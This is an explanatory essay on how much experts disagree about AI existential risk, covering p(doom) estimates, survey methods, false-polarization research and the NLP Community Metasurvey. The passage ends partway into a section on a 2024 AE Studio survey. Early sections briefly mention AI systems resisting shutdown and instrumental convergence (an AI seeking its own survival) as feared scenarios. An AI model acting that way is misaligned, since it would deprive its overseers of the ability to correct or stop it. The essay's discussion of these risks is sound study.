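# How much do experts really disagree about AI risk?

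## What does it mean to say that experts disagree about AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) does serious harm. The phrase covers fraud and biased decisions, but the most prominent debate is about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Those who fear it mostly worry that people could use very capable AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses, or could lose control of AI systems that resist being shut down. No established figure exists for how likely either is, so people who work on AI share personal estimates. They call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and often give it without a date or a definition of doom.

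Accounts of the disagreement over AI risk usually put two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, thinks catastrophe is almost certain. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks it is almost impossible, and told TIME that the claim of an existential risk was "preposterous". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) introduces a survey of 111 AI experts with these two, giving Yampolskiy's estimate as 99% and LeCun's as effectively zero. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave the figures as 99.999999% and less than 0.01%, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* used the same two men in September 2026.

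The contrast between LeCun and Yampolskiy shows very little about what other experts think. The highest and lowest answers would be the same whether the other experts all sat near 5% or had split into two opposing halves. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. When they asked some of these researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. That is far closer to LeCun's figure than to Yampolskiy's in percentage points, but it is still at least 500 times LeCun's figure. How much these experts seem to disagree therefore depends partly on whether their estimates are compared by difference or by ratio.

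### Four kinds of disagreement

Two people who disagree about AI risk may be using the same words for different things, giving different probabilities to the same event, holding different values or priorities, or favouring different policies. People disagree in one of these ways but not another more often than the public debate suggests.

The word "doom" causes trouble because people use it to mean different things. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of them: AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Some people mean literal extinction, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers does when he writes "x-risk" in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Others, as Axios points out, include the collapse of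 civilization or a loss of human control over society. Even an estimate with a date can be misreported. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted those words correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030.

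A reader's comment under King's essay describes two people, Alice and Bob, who both expect AI to take power away from humanity but not to kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and gives it a 90% chance, while Bob counts only extinction and says 5%. They seem to be 85 percentage points apart, even though they share the same forecast. Bob also thinks losing power is acceptable in exchange for building AI. Alice may well disagree, but their different definitions of "doom" hide this from both of them.

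Two people disagree about a probability only if they are answering the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a documented record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). Both groups estimated the same event by the same date, so differences in definition can explain little of that gap.

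People who share a forecast can still disagree because their values differ. Elon Musk, in remarks reported by TechRadar, put the chance that AI ends humanity at "about 10% or 20%", saying he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and added that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. Someone could accept Musk's number and still hold that no benefit justifies such a gamble with other people's lives. People who share a forecast can also have different priorities. Shendruk thinks talk of extinction draws attention from harms that AI does now, and cites a Canadian retiree who lost nearly $1 million to a deepfake scam. That complaint doesn't depend on whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%.

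Experts also disagree about policy. Yampolskiy answered Musk by calling for an end to the development of the technology, arguing that an uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad whoever builds it. Musk wanted to keep building and never force an AI to lie. They also disagreed about the probability, since Yampolskiy called Musk's figure "a bit too conservative", but a reader who treats the whole exchange as a disagreement about forecasts will misjudge how much of it new evidence could settle.

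Forecasts of AI risk also depend on assumptions about policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects AI to kill everyone if development continues, dislikes using p(doom) to compare views. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he objects that the number depends on what people do about the danger, and that "people with the same numbers may have wildly different models". For example, someone who is sure governments will step in and someone who thinks the machines will be harmless could both say 5%. Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. That question leaves open whose policy and how much prevention it means, but it would distinguish these two people.

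### Who counts as an expert

Who counts as an expert is also a choice. At least five groups could reasonably be called experts, and each knows a different part of the problem.

Researchers who publish on machine learning know how current systems work, and there are enough of them for a large survey. Many have never studied the arguments about catastrophe. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek certain things that help it reach that goal, such as its own survival. Safety researchers know those arguments well, though the few in Field's sample knew somewhat less about the harder statistical methods of machine learning. They also often chose their field because the danger already worried them. Economists study growth and automation, which bears on how fast AI could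 transform society but hardly on whether anyone could control it. Forecasters are practiced at turning scattered evidence into probabilities. Staff at AI companies see systems before the public does, and their money and reputations depend on what people believe about those systems.

A survey's average answer therefore changes with the mix of experts who respond, even if nobody changes their mind. About two thirds of Field's respondents were academics and about one in eleven were safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme.

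A track record could decide which group deserves the most weight on questions about elections or ceasefires. As the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains, a superforecaster who gives a 17% chance to each of hundreds of events, and sees about 17% of them happen, has earned some trust. But forecasters earn that trust on short-range questions with a history of similar events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the idea of superforecasting, tests predictions by fixing a clear outcome and a deadline and then waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, drily calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

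Narayanan and Kapoor go through the obstacles in more detail. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class, but there is no reference class for AI extinction that everyone accepts. Freitas Groff (2023) tried several and got starting estimates for extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Another obstacle is the long wait for an answer. The least obvious obstacle is rarity. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, and one always reported it while the other did the same but never went below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event, it would take a huge number of forecasts to be 95% sure that the first scores better. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate about a hundred million under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So even an excellent record on ordinary questions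 cannot show whether a forecaster's 1% for extinction should have been one in a million.

One partial remedy is to forecast smaller disasters as well. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Forecasts of the smaller disasters can be checked against what happens, but someone still has to argue that skill at predicting a thousand deaths carries over to predicting eight billion.

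Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers. Grace and colleagues accept much of the premise, since they find signs that their own respondents are not accurate forecasters, but they still rank AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess. Measuring how much experts disagree does not require settling this dispute, because an unreliable forecast can still be an accurate report of what someone thinks. But even where experts agree on a number, their agreement cannot show that it is right.

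### How to measure a spread of opinion

A person's first-order belief is their own view on a question, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is, and their second-order belief is what they think other people's views are. Grace and colleagues asked about something close to second-order beliefs when they had 671 researchers judge how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Only 10% said "a lot". Measuring actual disagreement requires data on first-order beliefs, and finding out whether people misjudge that disagreement requires data on both.

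The median, the answer with half the group above it and half below, is the usual summary of first-order beliefs. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, measures how spread out the answers are. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, also measures spread, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in percentage points. For the extinction question with the 5% median, Grace and colleagues report a mean of 16.2%, an interquartile range of 19 points and a standard deviation of 23 points. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

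None of these figures shows the shape of the distribution. Suppose half of a group says 5% and the other half says 45%. The mean is 25% and the standard deviation is 20 points. A group whose answers form one broad hump around 25% can have the same mean and standard deviation, even though it isn't split into two camps. Readers need the full set of answers to tell the two groups apart.

The choice of scale matters just as much. Suppose three experts answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their answers are within 10 percentage points of one another, which sounds like agreement, but the highest is a hundred times the lowest. The variance is about 20, and the 10% answer accounts for two thirds of it, while the tenfold gap between the other two barely affects it.

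| Two answers | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the answers | Ratio of the chances that no catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 0.1% and 10% | 9.9 | 100 | 1.11 |
| 50% and 99% | 49 | 2 | 50 |
| 99% and 99.999999% | 1 | 1.01 | 1,000,000 |

The estimates in the last row are all Yampolskiy's. Field reports his estimate as 99%, Business Insider as 99.9% within the next hundred years, and TechRadar as 99.999999%. These figures differ by less than one percentage point, but the highest gives humanity a chance of escape a million times smaller than the lowest does. He probably meant "almost certainly" each time.

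Percentage points are the right scale for expected losses, because the expected number of deaths rises in proportion to the probability. Gowers estimates that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same calculation, the 9.9-point gap between the lowest and highest of the three experts' estimates amounts to about 800 million lives.

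Ratios are the right scale for comparing AI with other dangers, or for asking whether a risk crosses some line. A government that acts on any risk above 1% would act on an expert's estimate of 10% but not on one of 0.1%. Ratios of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not) also show how much evidence separates two people. By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how many times better the evidence fits catastrophe than safety. Moving from 0.1% to 10% takes evidence that fits catastrophe about 111 times better, and moving from 50% to 99% takes evidence that fits it 99 times better. The two moves need evidence of nearly the same strength, though the second is five times as large in percentage points.

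The same disagreement can look small in percentage points and large as a ratio. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that an AI expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower one differ by a factor of at least 100. The same two estimates differ by about 12 percentage points. Both descriptions are accurate, and a writer who gives only one is taking a side on how large the disagreement is.

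### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that experts disagree less than their public dispute suggests. If so, their answers would move closer together when they all answered the same question, with a set date and defined terms. Most answers would cluster around a single peak, well inside the best-known extremes. Experts would also think their opponents' views were further from their own than they are, an error psychologists call false polarization.

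The rival hypothesis is that the dispute accurately reflects those beliefs. If so, the gap should remain when experts use the same definition, with their answers falling in separate clusters or differing by orders of magnitude. Much of the variance should lie between identifiable camps. People on each side should be able to describe the other side's view accurately and name the cruxes, the questions whose answers would substantially change their minds.

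The answer may differ among the four kinds of disagreement. Experts might exaggerate how much they differ over probability but be entirely right about how much they differ over policy. Answers to a single survey question won't settle the matter either. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which looks like consensus, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, which looks like a split. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements, since the percentages add up to 120.

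## Can a dispute look wider than the gap between the people in it?

People often think the two sides of a dispute are further apart than they are. *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States* (Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues, 2015) lists examples going back to the Vietnam War, when students at the University of Oregon overestimated the distance between pro-war "hawks" and anti-war "doves". Later studies found the same error in arguments over abortion, affirmative action and which authors English departments should teach. Most of this research is about American politics, and its subjects are mainly students and voters, so it doesn't show that the dispute over AI risk also looks wider than it is.

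Researchers measure the error by comparing two gaps. The actual gap is the distance between the two sides' average views, which researchers find by asking people what they believe. The perceived gap is the distance between the averages that people guess for the two sides. Westfall and colleagues subtract the actual gap from the perceived gap, so a positive result means that people exaggerate. Suppose two sides average 3.5 and 4.5 on a 7-point scale, but people guess 2.5 and 5.5. The actual gap is 1 point and the perceived gap is 3, so people exaggerate by 2 points. They are still right that the sides disagree and about which side holds which view. In *False polarization*, a review of the research, Fernbach and Van Boven (2021) call the term "false polarization" "somewhat misleading" because the polarization exists and people are wrong only about its size.

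### What students and voters get wrong

In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) asked 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life Stanford students, recruited from campus groups, what they believed about abortion and what they thought others believed. The researchers described six women who had chosen abortion, for reasons ranging from rape to a threatened career. On average, pro-choice students felt 2.0 points more sympathy for the women than pro-life students did, but pro-choice students guessed that the gap was 3.3 points, and pro-life students guessed 3.7. Pro-life students felt more sympathy than either pro-choice or pro-life students expected them to.

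Robinson and colleagues also asked 66 strongly pro-choice and 22 strongly pro-life psychology students whether certain things would happen if the courts restricted abortion. The table gives the percentage-point gap between the two sides in the share who said yes.

| Predicted consequence | Actual gap | Pro-choice students' guess | Pro-life students' guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| More women die from illegal abortions | 18 | 61 | 42 |
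| More mistreated children | 30 | 46 | 31 |
| Only rich women can get abortions | 10 | 29 | 18 |
| Wider use of birth control | 29 | 21 | 17 |
| Most unwanted babies find adoptive parents | 45 | 43 | 35 |

Both sides greatly overestimated the gap over deaths from illegal abortions. In fact, 82% of the pro-life students also expected such deaths. But on the two hopeful predictions, the actual gap was slightly wider than either side guessed, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pro-life students guessed the gap over mistreated children almost exactly, but only because they underestimated both sides' agreement with the statement by similar amounts, more than 25 points each.

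In a second study, Robinson and colleagues asked students about the death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man who was hit and killed by a passing car in 1986 while running from a group of white pursuers in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York. The 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral students read a summary of the case and judged 12 disputed statements about it. On a scale from 0 (most hostile to Griffith) to 100 (most hostile to his pursuers), liberals averaged 63 and conservatives 54, a gap of 9 points. Liberals and conservatives both guessed a gap of about 36 points, and the neutral students guessed 41. None of the 20 conservatives was as hostile to Griffith as all three groups expected the average conservative to be.

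These are small samples from one university, and Robinson and colleagues warn that student partisans may be more moderate than partisans elsewhere. Westfall and colleagues used a nationally representative survey, the American National Election Study, with more than 20,000 responses between 1970 and 2008 on ten issues such as defence spending and health insurance. Respondents placed themselves on a 7-point scale and then placed the Democratic and Republican parties on it. On every issue, the gap they perceived between the parties was wider than the actual gap between the average self-described Democrat and the average self-described Republican. After the researchers divided each gap by the spread of the answers, the perceived gap was often about twice the actual one. Real differences between the parties grew over those decades, and the exaggeration did not shrink.

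The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra found a similar ratio in 2016. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, they asked a nationally representative sample about issues such as immigration and the capital gains tax, and had the respondents guess where "typical" Democrats and Republicans stood. Pacific Standard's *(Mis)perceiving Political Polarization* reports that the two parties' voters averaged about 3.4 and 4.5 on a 7-point scale, but people placed them at about 2.9 and 5.1. People therefore saw the gap as about 2.2 points, twice its actual size.

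### Why people might imagine a wider gap

Robinson and colleagues trace the error to naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is. A naive realist expects any reasonable person to see the same facts, and so naturally attributes disagreement to ideological bias. People biased in this way would be expected to take the party line on every question, so the naive realist expects opponents to be more extreme and more consistent than they are.

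The Howard Beach study tested part of this chain. Liberals rated the influence of ideology on their own judgments at 4.2, on other liberals' at 5.1 and on conservatives' at 5.5. Conservatives gave themselves 3.7, other conservatives 5.4 and liberals 5.7. Students on each side thus saw themselves as unusually fair-minded members of a biased group. The neutral students had no side to defend but still made the largest error, and Robinson and colleagues conclude that the error doesn't require hostility to opponents. Everyone in the study seems to have overestimated how much taking a side affects a person's beliefs.

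Sorting people into categories may be enough to produce some of that inflation. Fernbach and Van Boven explain that when people divide a continuous range into two categories, they exaggerate the differences between the categories and the similarities within each one. American states look more polarized on a map coloured red and blue than on one in shades of purple. The error seems to be larger among people who belong to one of the categories. In Westfall and colleagues' data, Democrats and Republicans both rated the opposing party as more extreme than independents did, and their own party too, but by much less. Fernbach and Van Boven also say that anger makes people think more crudely about categories. In an experiment about Hurricane Katrina and a mass shooting, people whom the researchers had made angry saw a wider gap between the parties.

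A group's extreme members are also easier to picture. *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, by Druckman, Klar and colleagues, found that when Americans answer questions about "Democrats" or "the Republican Party", they think of politically engaged ideologues. The paper also reports that the partisans who provoke the most hostility are a small minority of each party. Levendusky and Malhotra's *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) found that news stories about polarization made people think the electorate was more polarized. The same stories made voters' own positions more moderate but increased their dislike of the other party.

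The people who most exaggerate the gap between two sides may also do more of the talking. Westfall and colleagues found that people who saw a wide gap between the political parties were more likely to report voting, giving money and trying to persuade others. About 58% of those who saw no gap said they had voted, compared with 70% of those who saw a gap of 4 points. The survey can't show whether seeing a wide gap pushes people into politics or political work leads them to see one.

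People with mixed views may keep quiet. In *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025) studied partisans who move away from their party's usual view on an issue, such as a Republican who comes to favour restrictions on guns. In one study of 500 partisans, they asked some to predict how a fellow party member would react to their switching sides on abortion, immigration or guns, and asked the others how they would react to a member who switched. Across ten studies with 4,535 participants, people consistently expected a harsher response than they would have received. The average error was large, at 0.87 standard deviations.

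That finding shows why dissenters might stay silent even when they have little to fear, but the evidence that they do so is weaker. In a pilot survey of 131 partisans who had recently changed their minds, those who expected more rejection were somewhat more likely to report censoring themselves (a correlation of 0.22). If many dissenters censor themselves, each side will look more uniform than it is, both to outsiders and to its own members.

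### Agreement that a group fails to notice

Most members of a group can misjudge what most members believe, even when nobody is comparing two sides. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Climate change is the best-studied recent case, and some of the evidence is about elites.

Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, ran six surveys of the public in the United States and China and of American political and intellectual elites, including legislative staff. Every group tended to underestimate how many people held pro-climate views. People in every group also leaned toward their own opinion when guessing other people's. Mildenberger and Tingley explain this egocentric bias as a shortcut in which people start from their own opinion and adjust for how others differ, but stop adjusting too soon. Education and a job in politics did not remove either error.

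Respondents mostly understood why others held different views on climate change, but they misjudged how many people held them. So an expert who can explain an opponent's reasoning well may still be wrong about how many colleagues accept it.

Egocentric bias complicates a simple theory of exaggerated disagreement, because it makes people overestimate how many others agree with them. But a person can overestimate both how many people share their view and how far the remaining people's views are from it. A study that measures only how many people are thought to disagree, or only how far away their views are thought to be, will miss one of these errors.

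Two larger international studies confirm that people underestimate support for climate action. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by amounts ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) uses a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people thought only 43% would. The 69% may be too high because saying yes to a pollster costs nothing, so people who doubt that their neighbours would really pay could be partly right.

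Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the answers of a panel of prominent American economists to a wide range of policy questions. They found broad agreement on many of them, especially where a large body of research existed, and no sign of the separate liberal and conservative camps that someone who knew economists only from televised debates might have expected. They did not measure how far apart the economists thought they were, so the study is evidence only about the actual gap. If experts agree most where there is a lot of research, they may agree less about an AI catastrophe, which has never happened.

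### How much of the exaggeration is real

The simplest objection is that people who know very little would produce the same results. Suppose people know only that Democrats lean left of the middle and Republicans lean right. On a 7-point scale, they pick a random number from 1 to 4 for Democrats and from 4 to 7 for Republicans. Their guesses will average 2.5 and 5.5, which gives the same 3-point gap as the earlier example without naive realism, anger or vivid extremists. If the true averages were 1.5 and 6.5, the same people would still see a gap of 3, but the real gap would be 5. Random guessing therefore makes small gaps look larger and large gaps look smaller, which roughly fits the five abortion questions in the table.

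Westfall and colleagues noticed that their respondents seemed to centre their guesses on the middle of the scale. They treated this as irrelevant to the gap between the parties, but such guesses can widen the perceived gap too. They also excluded the 4.9% of respondents who usually had the parties the wrong way round. That is defensible, since those people were plainly mistaken, but removing negative gaps raises the average perceived gap.

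Ignorance alone does not explain these data. Random guessing would not explain why the same person saw a wider gap on issues where their own view was more extreme, or why partisans placed their opponents at more extreme positions than independents did. Most likely, people guess poorly and their loyalties make their guesses more extreme. It is hard to tell from averages how much each contributes.

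A similar objection applies to the climate results. Geiger and colleagues note that people generally overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones. Of their 11 countries, Indonesia had the smallest pro-climate majority (71%) and the smallest underestimate, while Brazil had the largest majority (88%) and the largest underestimate. A general tendency to guess closer to 50% would produce this pattern. It would not so easily explain the survey of 125 countries, where the actual figure was 69% and the guess was 43%, because that tendency could lower a guess to 55% but not below 50%.

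Another objection is that people answer a different question from the one they were asked. Someone asked to place "the Democratic Party" may think of its leaders or its loudest activists, and may place those quite accurately. Westfall and colleagues tested this with different wordings on 270 people. The perceived gap was 1.86 points for "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party", and 1.74 points for everyone who identifies with a party, not a significant difference. For party officials it was only 1.46 points. This is good evidence against the objection about wording, but weaker evidence about whom people picture. A person can read "those people who identify as Democrats" and still imagine an activist. Robinson and colleagues admitted that they could not rule this out, even though they had told their students exactly whose average to guess.

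The most serious challenge comes from researchers who asked the question differently. In 2024 Dias, Lelkes and Pearl, in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, reported five studies with 9,405 American adults. Instead of asking for the average Democrat's position, they gave people 20 tokens representing 20 Democrats and had them place each one on an 11-point scale. They did the same for Republicans. The issues were abortion, border control and gun control, where exaggeration should have been easy to find. People often misjudged the average partisan, but they underestimated how extreme that person was about as often as they overestimated it. Dias and colleagues suggest that the older findings may partly reflect how researchers asked the question.

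People in these studies thought each party, including their own, was less than half as varied as it was. An error like that can make a dispute look wider even when everyone guesses the averages correctly. Suppose two groups' averages are 2 points apart and the standard deviation within each group is 3 points. If the answers follow bell curves, the groups overlap by about 74%. Someone who knows both averages but thinks the standard deviation is 1.5 points will picture an overlap of about 50%, even though the perceived gap between the averages equals the actual gap.

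People might also answer carelessly, or in ways that make the other side look bad. Dias and colleagues tested this by offering some participants money for accuracy. The money made some of the guessed averages less extreme, by up to about 1.8 points on the 11-point scale, but did not affect how varied people thought the parties were. So at least some of the exaggeration in unpaid surveys is probably not sincere. Americans also misjudge who belongs to the parties. They think that 32% of Democratic supporters are LGBT, when the true figure is 6%, and that 38% of Republican supporters earn over $250,000 a year, when it is 2%. In *Polarization in your head* (The Monkey Cage, 2016), the political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood report experiments showing that people sincerely believe these figures and are not merely bad with numbers. But someone could be wrong about who belongs to the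 parties and still be right about the parties' opinions.

If people sincerely misjudge what others think, telling them the truth ought to change something, and sometimes it does. Mildenberger and Tingley found that support for climate policy rose after people learned what others thought. Fernbach and Van Boven describe a study in which partisans who saw their opponents' real positions then rated their own as less extreme. But in Geiger and colleagues' 11-country study, telling people how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change had almost no effect on what they were willing to do about it. They became slightly more willing to voice a pro-climate opinion, with an effect size of 0.05 and a plausible range that included zero. Because the survey took place in a single sitting, it can't show whether that small change lasted. Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence on such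 corrections mixed and say the corrections work best where misperceptions are large.

An error may have been real even if correcting it changes little. People may accept the right number and carry on as before because their behaviour depended on other things. But the small effect does limit what anyone should expect from telling AI experts that they agree more than they think. Two people who learn that their estimates are 1% and 10%, rather than the 0.1% and 90% they had imagined, still disagree by a factor of ten.

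### What a study of AI experts would have to measure

A study of AI experts would need to ask them first for the probability of one clearly defined event by a set date, and then to guess how other experts answered the same question. Some surveys have asked AI researchers about their colleagues' views, but asking how much they disagree with a typical colleague does not measure a perceived gap that can be compared with the real one.

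The researchers would also have to define the two sides. American voters can name their own party, but AI experts have no equivalent label. Sorting them by their probability of catastrophe would itself create an actual gap between the groups. It would be better to sort them by something else, such as whether they think AI development should slow down, and to tell respondents exactly how the groups were formed. Robinson and colleagues did this in their Howard Beach study, where they defined liberals and conservatives by the boxes they had ticked. Asking about "doomers" and "sceptics" instead would mostly measure what respondents think of Yampolskiy and LeCun.

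Respondents should place tokens for 20 experts from each side, to show how varied they think each side is. The scale needs careful design, because most estimates of extinction risk are close to zero. If a group's true median is 5%, a guess can be up to 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high, so careless guesses alone will make the group look more worried than it is. Marks at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and so on would spread out the low answers.

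The exaggeration should also be reported in both percentage points and ratios. Suppose the median estimate is 10% among worried experts and 1% among unworried experts. Everyone guesses the worried median correctly but thinks the unworried median is 0.01%. The actual gap is 9 percentage points and the perceived gap is 9.99, so people seem nearly right. But the worried median is actually 10 times the unworried one, and people think it is 1,000 times as high.

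Researchers could separate bias from ignorance by asking the same experts to guess their colleagues' answers to a technical question that nobody argues about in public. If the guesses are just as wrong on that question, the public dispute is probably not causing the errors. Paying for accurate guesses would discourage careless and tactical ones. Anonymity would also help measure the actual gap, especially for staff at AI companies, whose stated views may differ from their private ones.

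Such a study could find the opposite of false polarization, that experts disagree more than they realize. A safety researcher who works every day among worried colleagues, and who starts from their views when guessing everyone else's, might think the whole field is nearly as worried.

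## Do AI researchers know what their colleagues think?

On most questions about AI risk, nobody has asked the experts to guess one another's answers. The largest attempt to do something similar is the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022 and reported it in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023). They took the idea from two philosophers, David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that the received wisdom in their own field rested more on what most philosophers believed the majority view to be than on the actual majority view.

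Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 strongly worded statements. They had no neutral option, although they could reject a question as ill-posed or say they knew too little to answer. They then guessed what share of the field's active authors would agree, choosing one of five brackets from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues counted each guess as the middle of its bracket and averaged the guesses. An active author was anyone with at least two papers in the field's main venues in the past three years. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them (about 5%) answered.

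| Statement (shortened) | Average guess | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests) | 65% | 88% |
| AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
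| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent progress is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |

Respondents' guess about scaling, which means giving existing kinds of model more data and computing power, was the least accurate of their 32 guesses. About five in six of those who took a side rejected a claim about how far scaling could go, but respondents thought their field was split almost evenly. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others believe, and it made the field look much more divided than it was. Michael and colleagues suspect that the excitement about very large models at the time did not reflect what most NLP researchers believed.

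Respondents were divided on AGI, and their average guesses about the split were almost exactly right. Since NLP researchers also imagined a controversy over method that barely existed, the survey gives some support to both hypotheses about AI risk. The AGI result matters more here because it is closer to AI risk. The result on method is still relevant, since people who expect existing methods to go a long way have more reason to expect very capable AI soon.

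Across the survey, respondents rarely underestimated how controversial a statement was. Michael and colleagues found only two clear cases, both about whether NLP would need expert knowledge of language built into its systems. They suggest that underestimates may be rare because social media amplifies controversy, or because people who are unsure guess something near 50%.

### Good averages and poor guesses

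The second explanation accounts for a lot. The average guesses were all between 35% and 73%, while the true figures ranged from 17% to 89%. On the two AGI statements the true figures were 57% and 58%, so people who knew nothing about their colleagues' views and guessed near the middle would also have looked well informed.

The catastrophe statement is a better test, because only 36% agreed with it and the average guess was still within a point. Another statement, that text-only tests can measure whether a model understands language, also had 36% agreement, but the average guess was 47%. That suggests respondents knew something about their colleagues' views on catastrophe. But they may instead have assumed that any harsh or alarming claim attracts a little over a third of the field, which happened to be right for catastrophe. Four other statements said that most research of a certain kind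 was "on the wrong track", and the average guesses for these were all between 35% and 38%, even though actual agreement ranged from 37% to 50%.

Individual guesses can also be far off even when their average is accurate. In a longer version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) compared people's errors with how confident they were in their guesses. The 5% who called themselves completely confident did worst, missing by an average of 20.9 percentage points, while those who were "slightly confident" did best, missing by 18.5. The completely confident group had only around 16 people, and its error differed significantly only from that of the best group, so this is weak evidence that confidence makes people worse at guessing, but better evidence that it didn't help.

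Someone who ticked the middle bracket for every statement would have missed by about 17 points, less than even the best group's error. The averages of everyone's guesses missed by only about 12 points, because guesses that were too high and too low partly cancelled out. For example, 41% agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems, and the average guess was 35%, but 31% of respondents guessed that fewer than one in five would agree. Michael and colleagues conclude that "the community has a good sense" that AGI is controversial. That is true of the average guess, but many members of the community may not have had that sense.

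### What the catastrophe question leaves out

Respondents guessed how many colleagues would call a catastrophe plausible, but not how likely those colleagues thought it was. We therefore can't calculate how far apart they believed the field to be, and even a perfect guess about the catastrophe statement would not show that they understood the real gap. A researcher might correctly guess that a third of the field would agree with the statement, but wrongly imagine that this third expected a catastrophe, when some of them might call even a 1% chance plausible.

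The respondents' answers suggest that many used "plausible" in a weak sense. Of those who thought NLP research would have a good effect on the world, 32% also thought a catastrophe was plausible, and 23% of all respondents held both views. Respondents who held both views may have thought the danger was real but unlikely, or worth accepting for the benefits. Some respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and said they would have agreed with a milder version. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people design and deploy them. Michael and colleagues also told respondents to use whatever definition of AGI they preferred.

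The sample is also a problem. People living in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body. The Asia-Pacific region had 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Almost three quarters of respondents were academics, and more respondents heard about the survey on Twitter than anywhere else. Respondents were predicting the views of all active authors, but Michael and colleagues could check the predictions only against the people who replied. A respondent who expected many answers from industry could therefore have predicted the field's views correctly and still not matched the survey results. It is hard to explain the scaling result this way, though, because the average guess would be correct only if support among all active authors were nearly three times what it was among respondents.

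The survey's most important limitation is that it closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When Michael and colleagues published the final version in 2023, they warned that views on scaling and AGI might already have changed. Their results show that AI researchers can badly misjudge one another's views, but they aren't a reliable guide to what researchers think in 2026, or to what researchers think their colleagues think.

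### Safety researchers who overestimated their colleagues' gloom

Two years later, AE Studio, a company that does some AI safety research, put similar questions to about 125 researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It also surveyed about 250 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports the results. Both groups rated a series of claims on a five-point scale and later rated how strongly their community as a whole believed each one.

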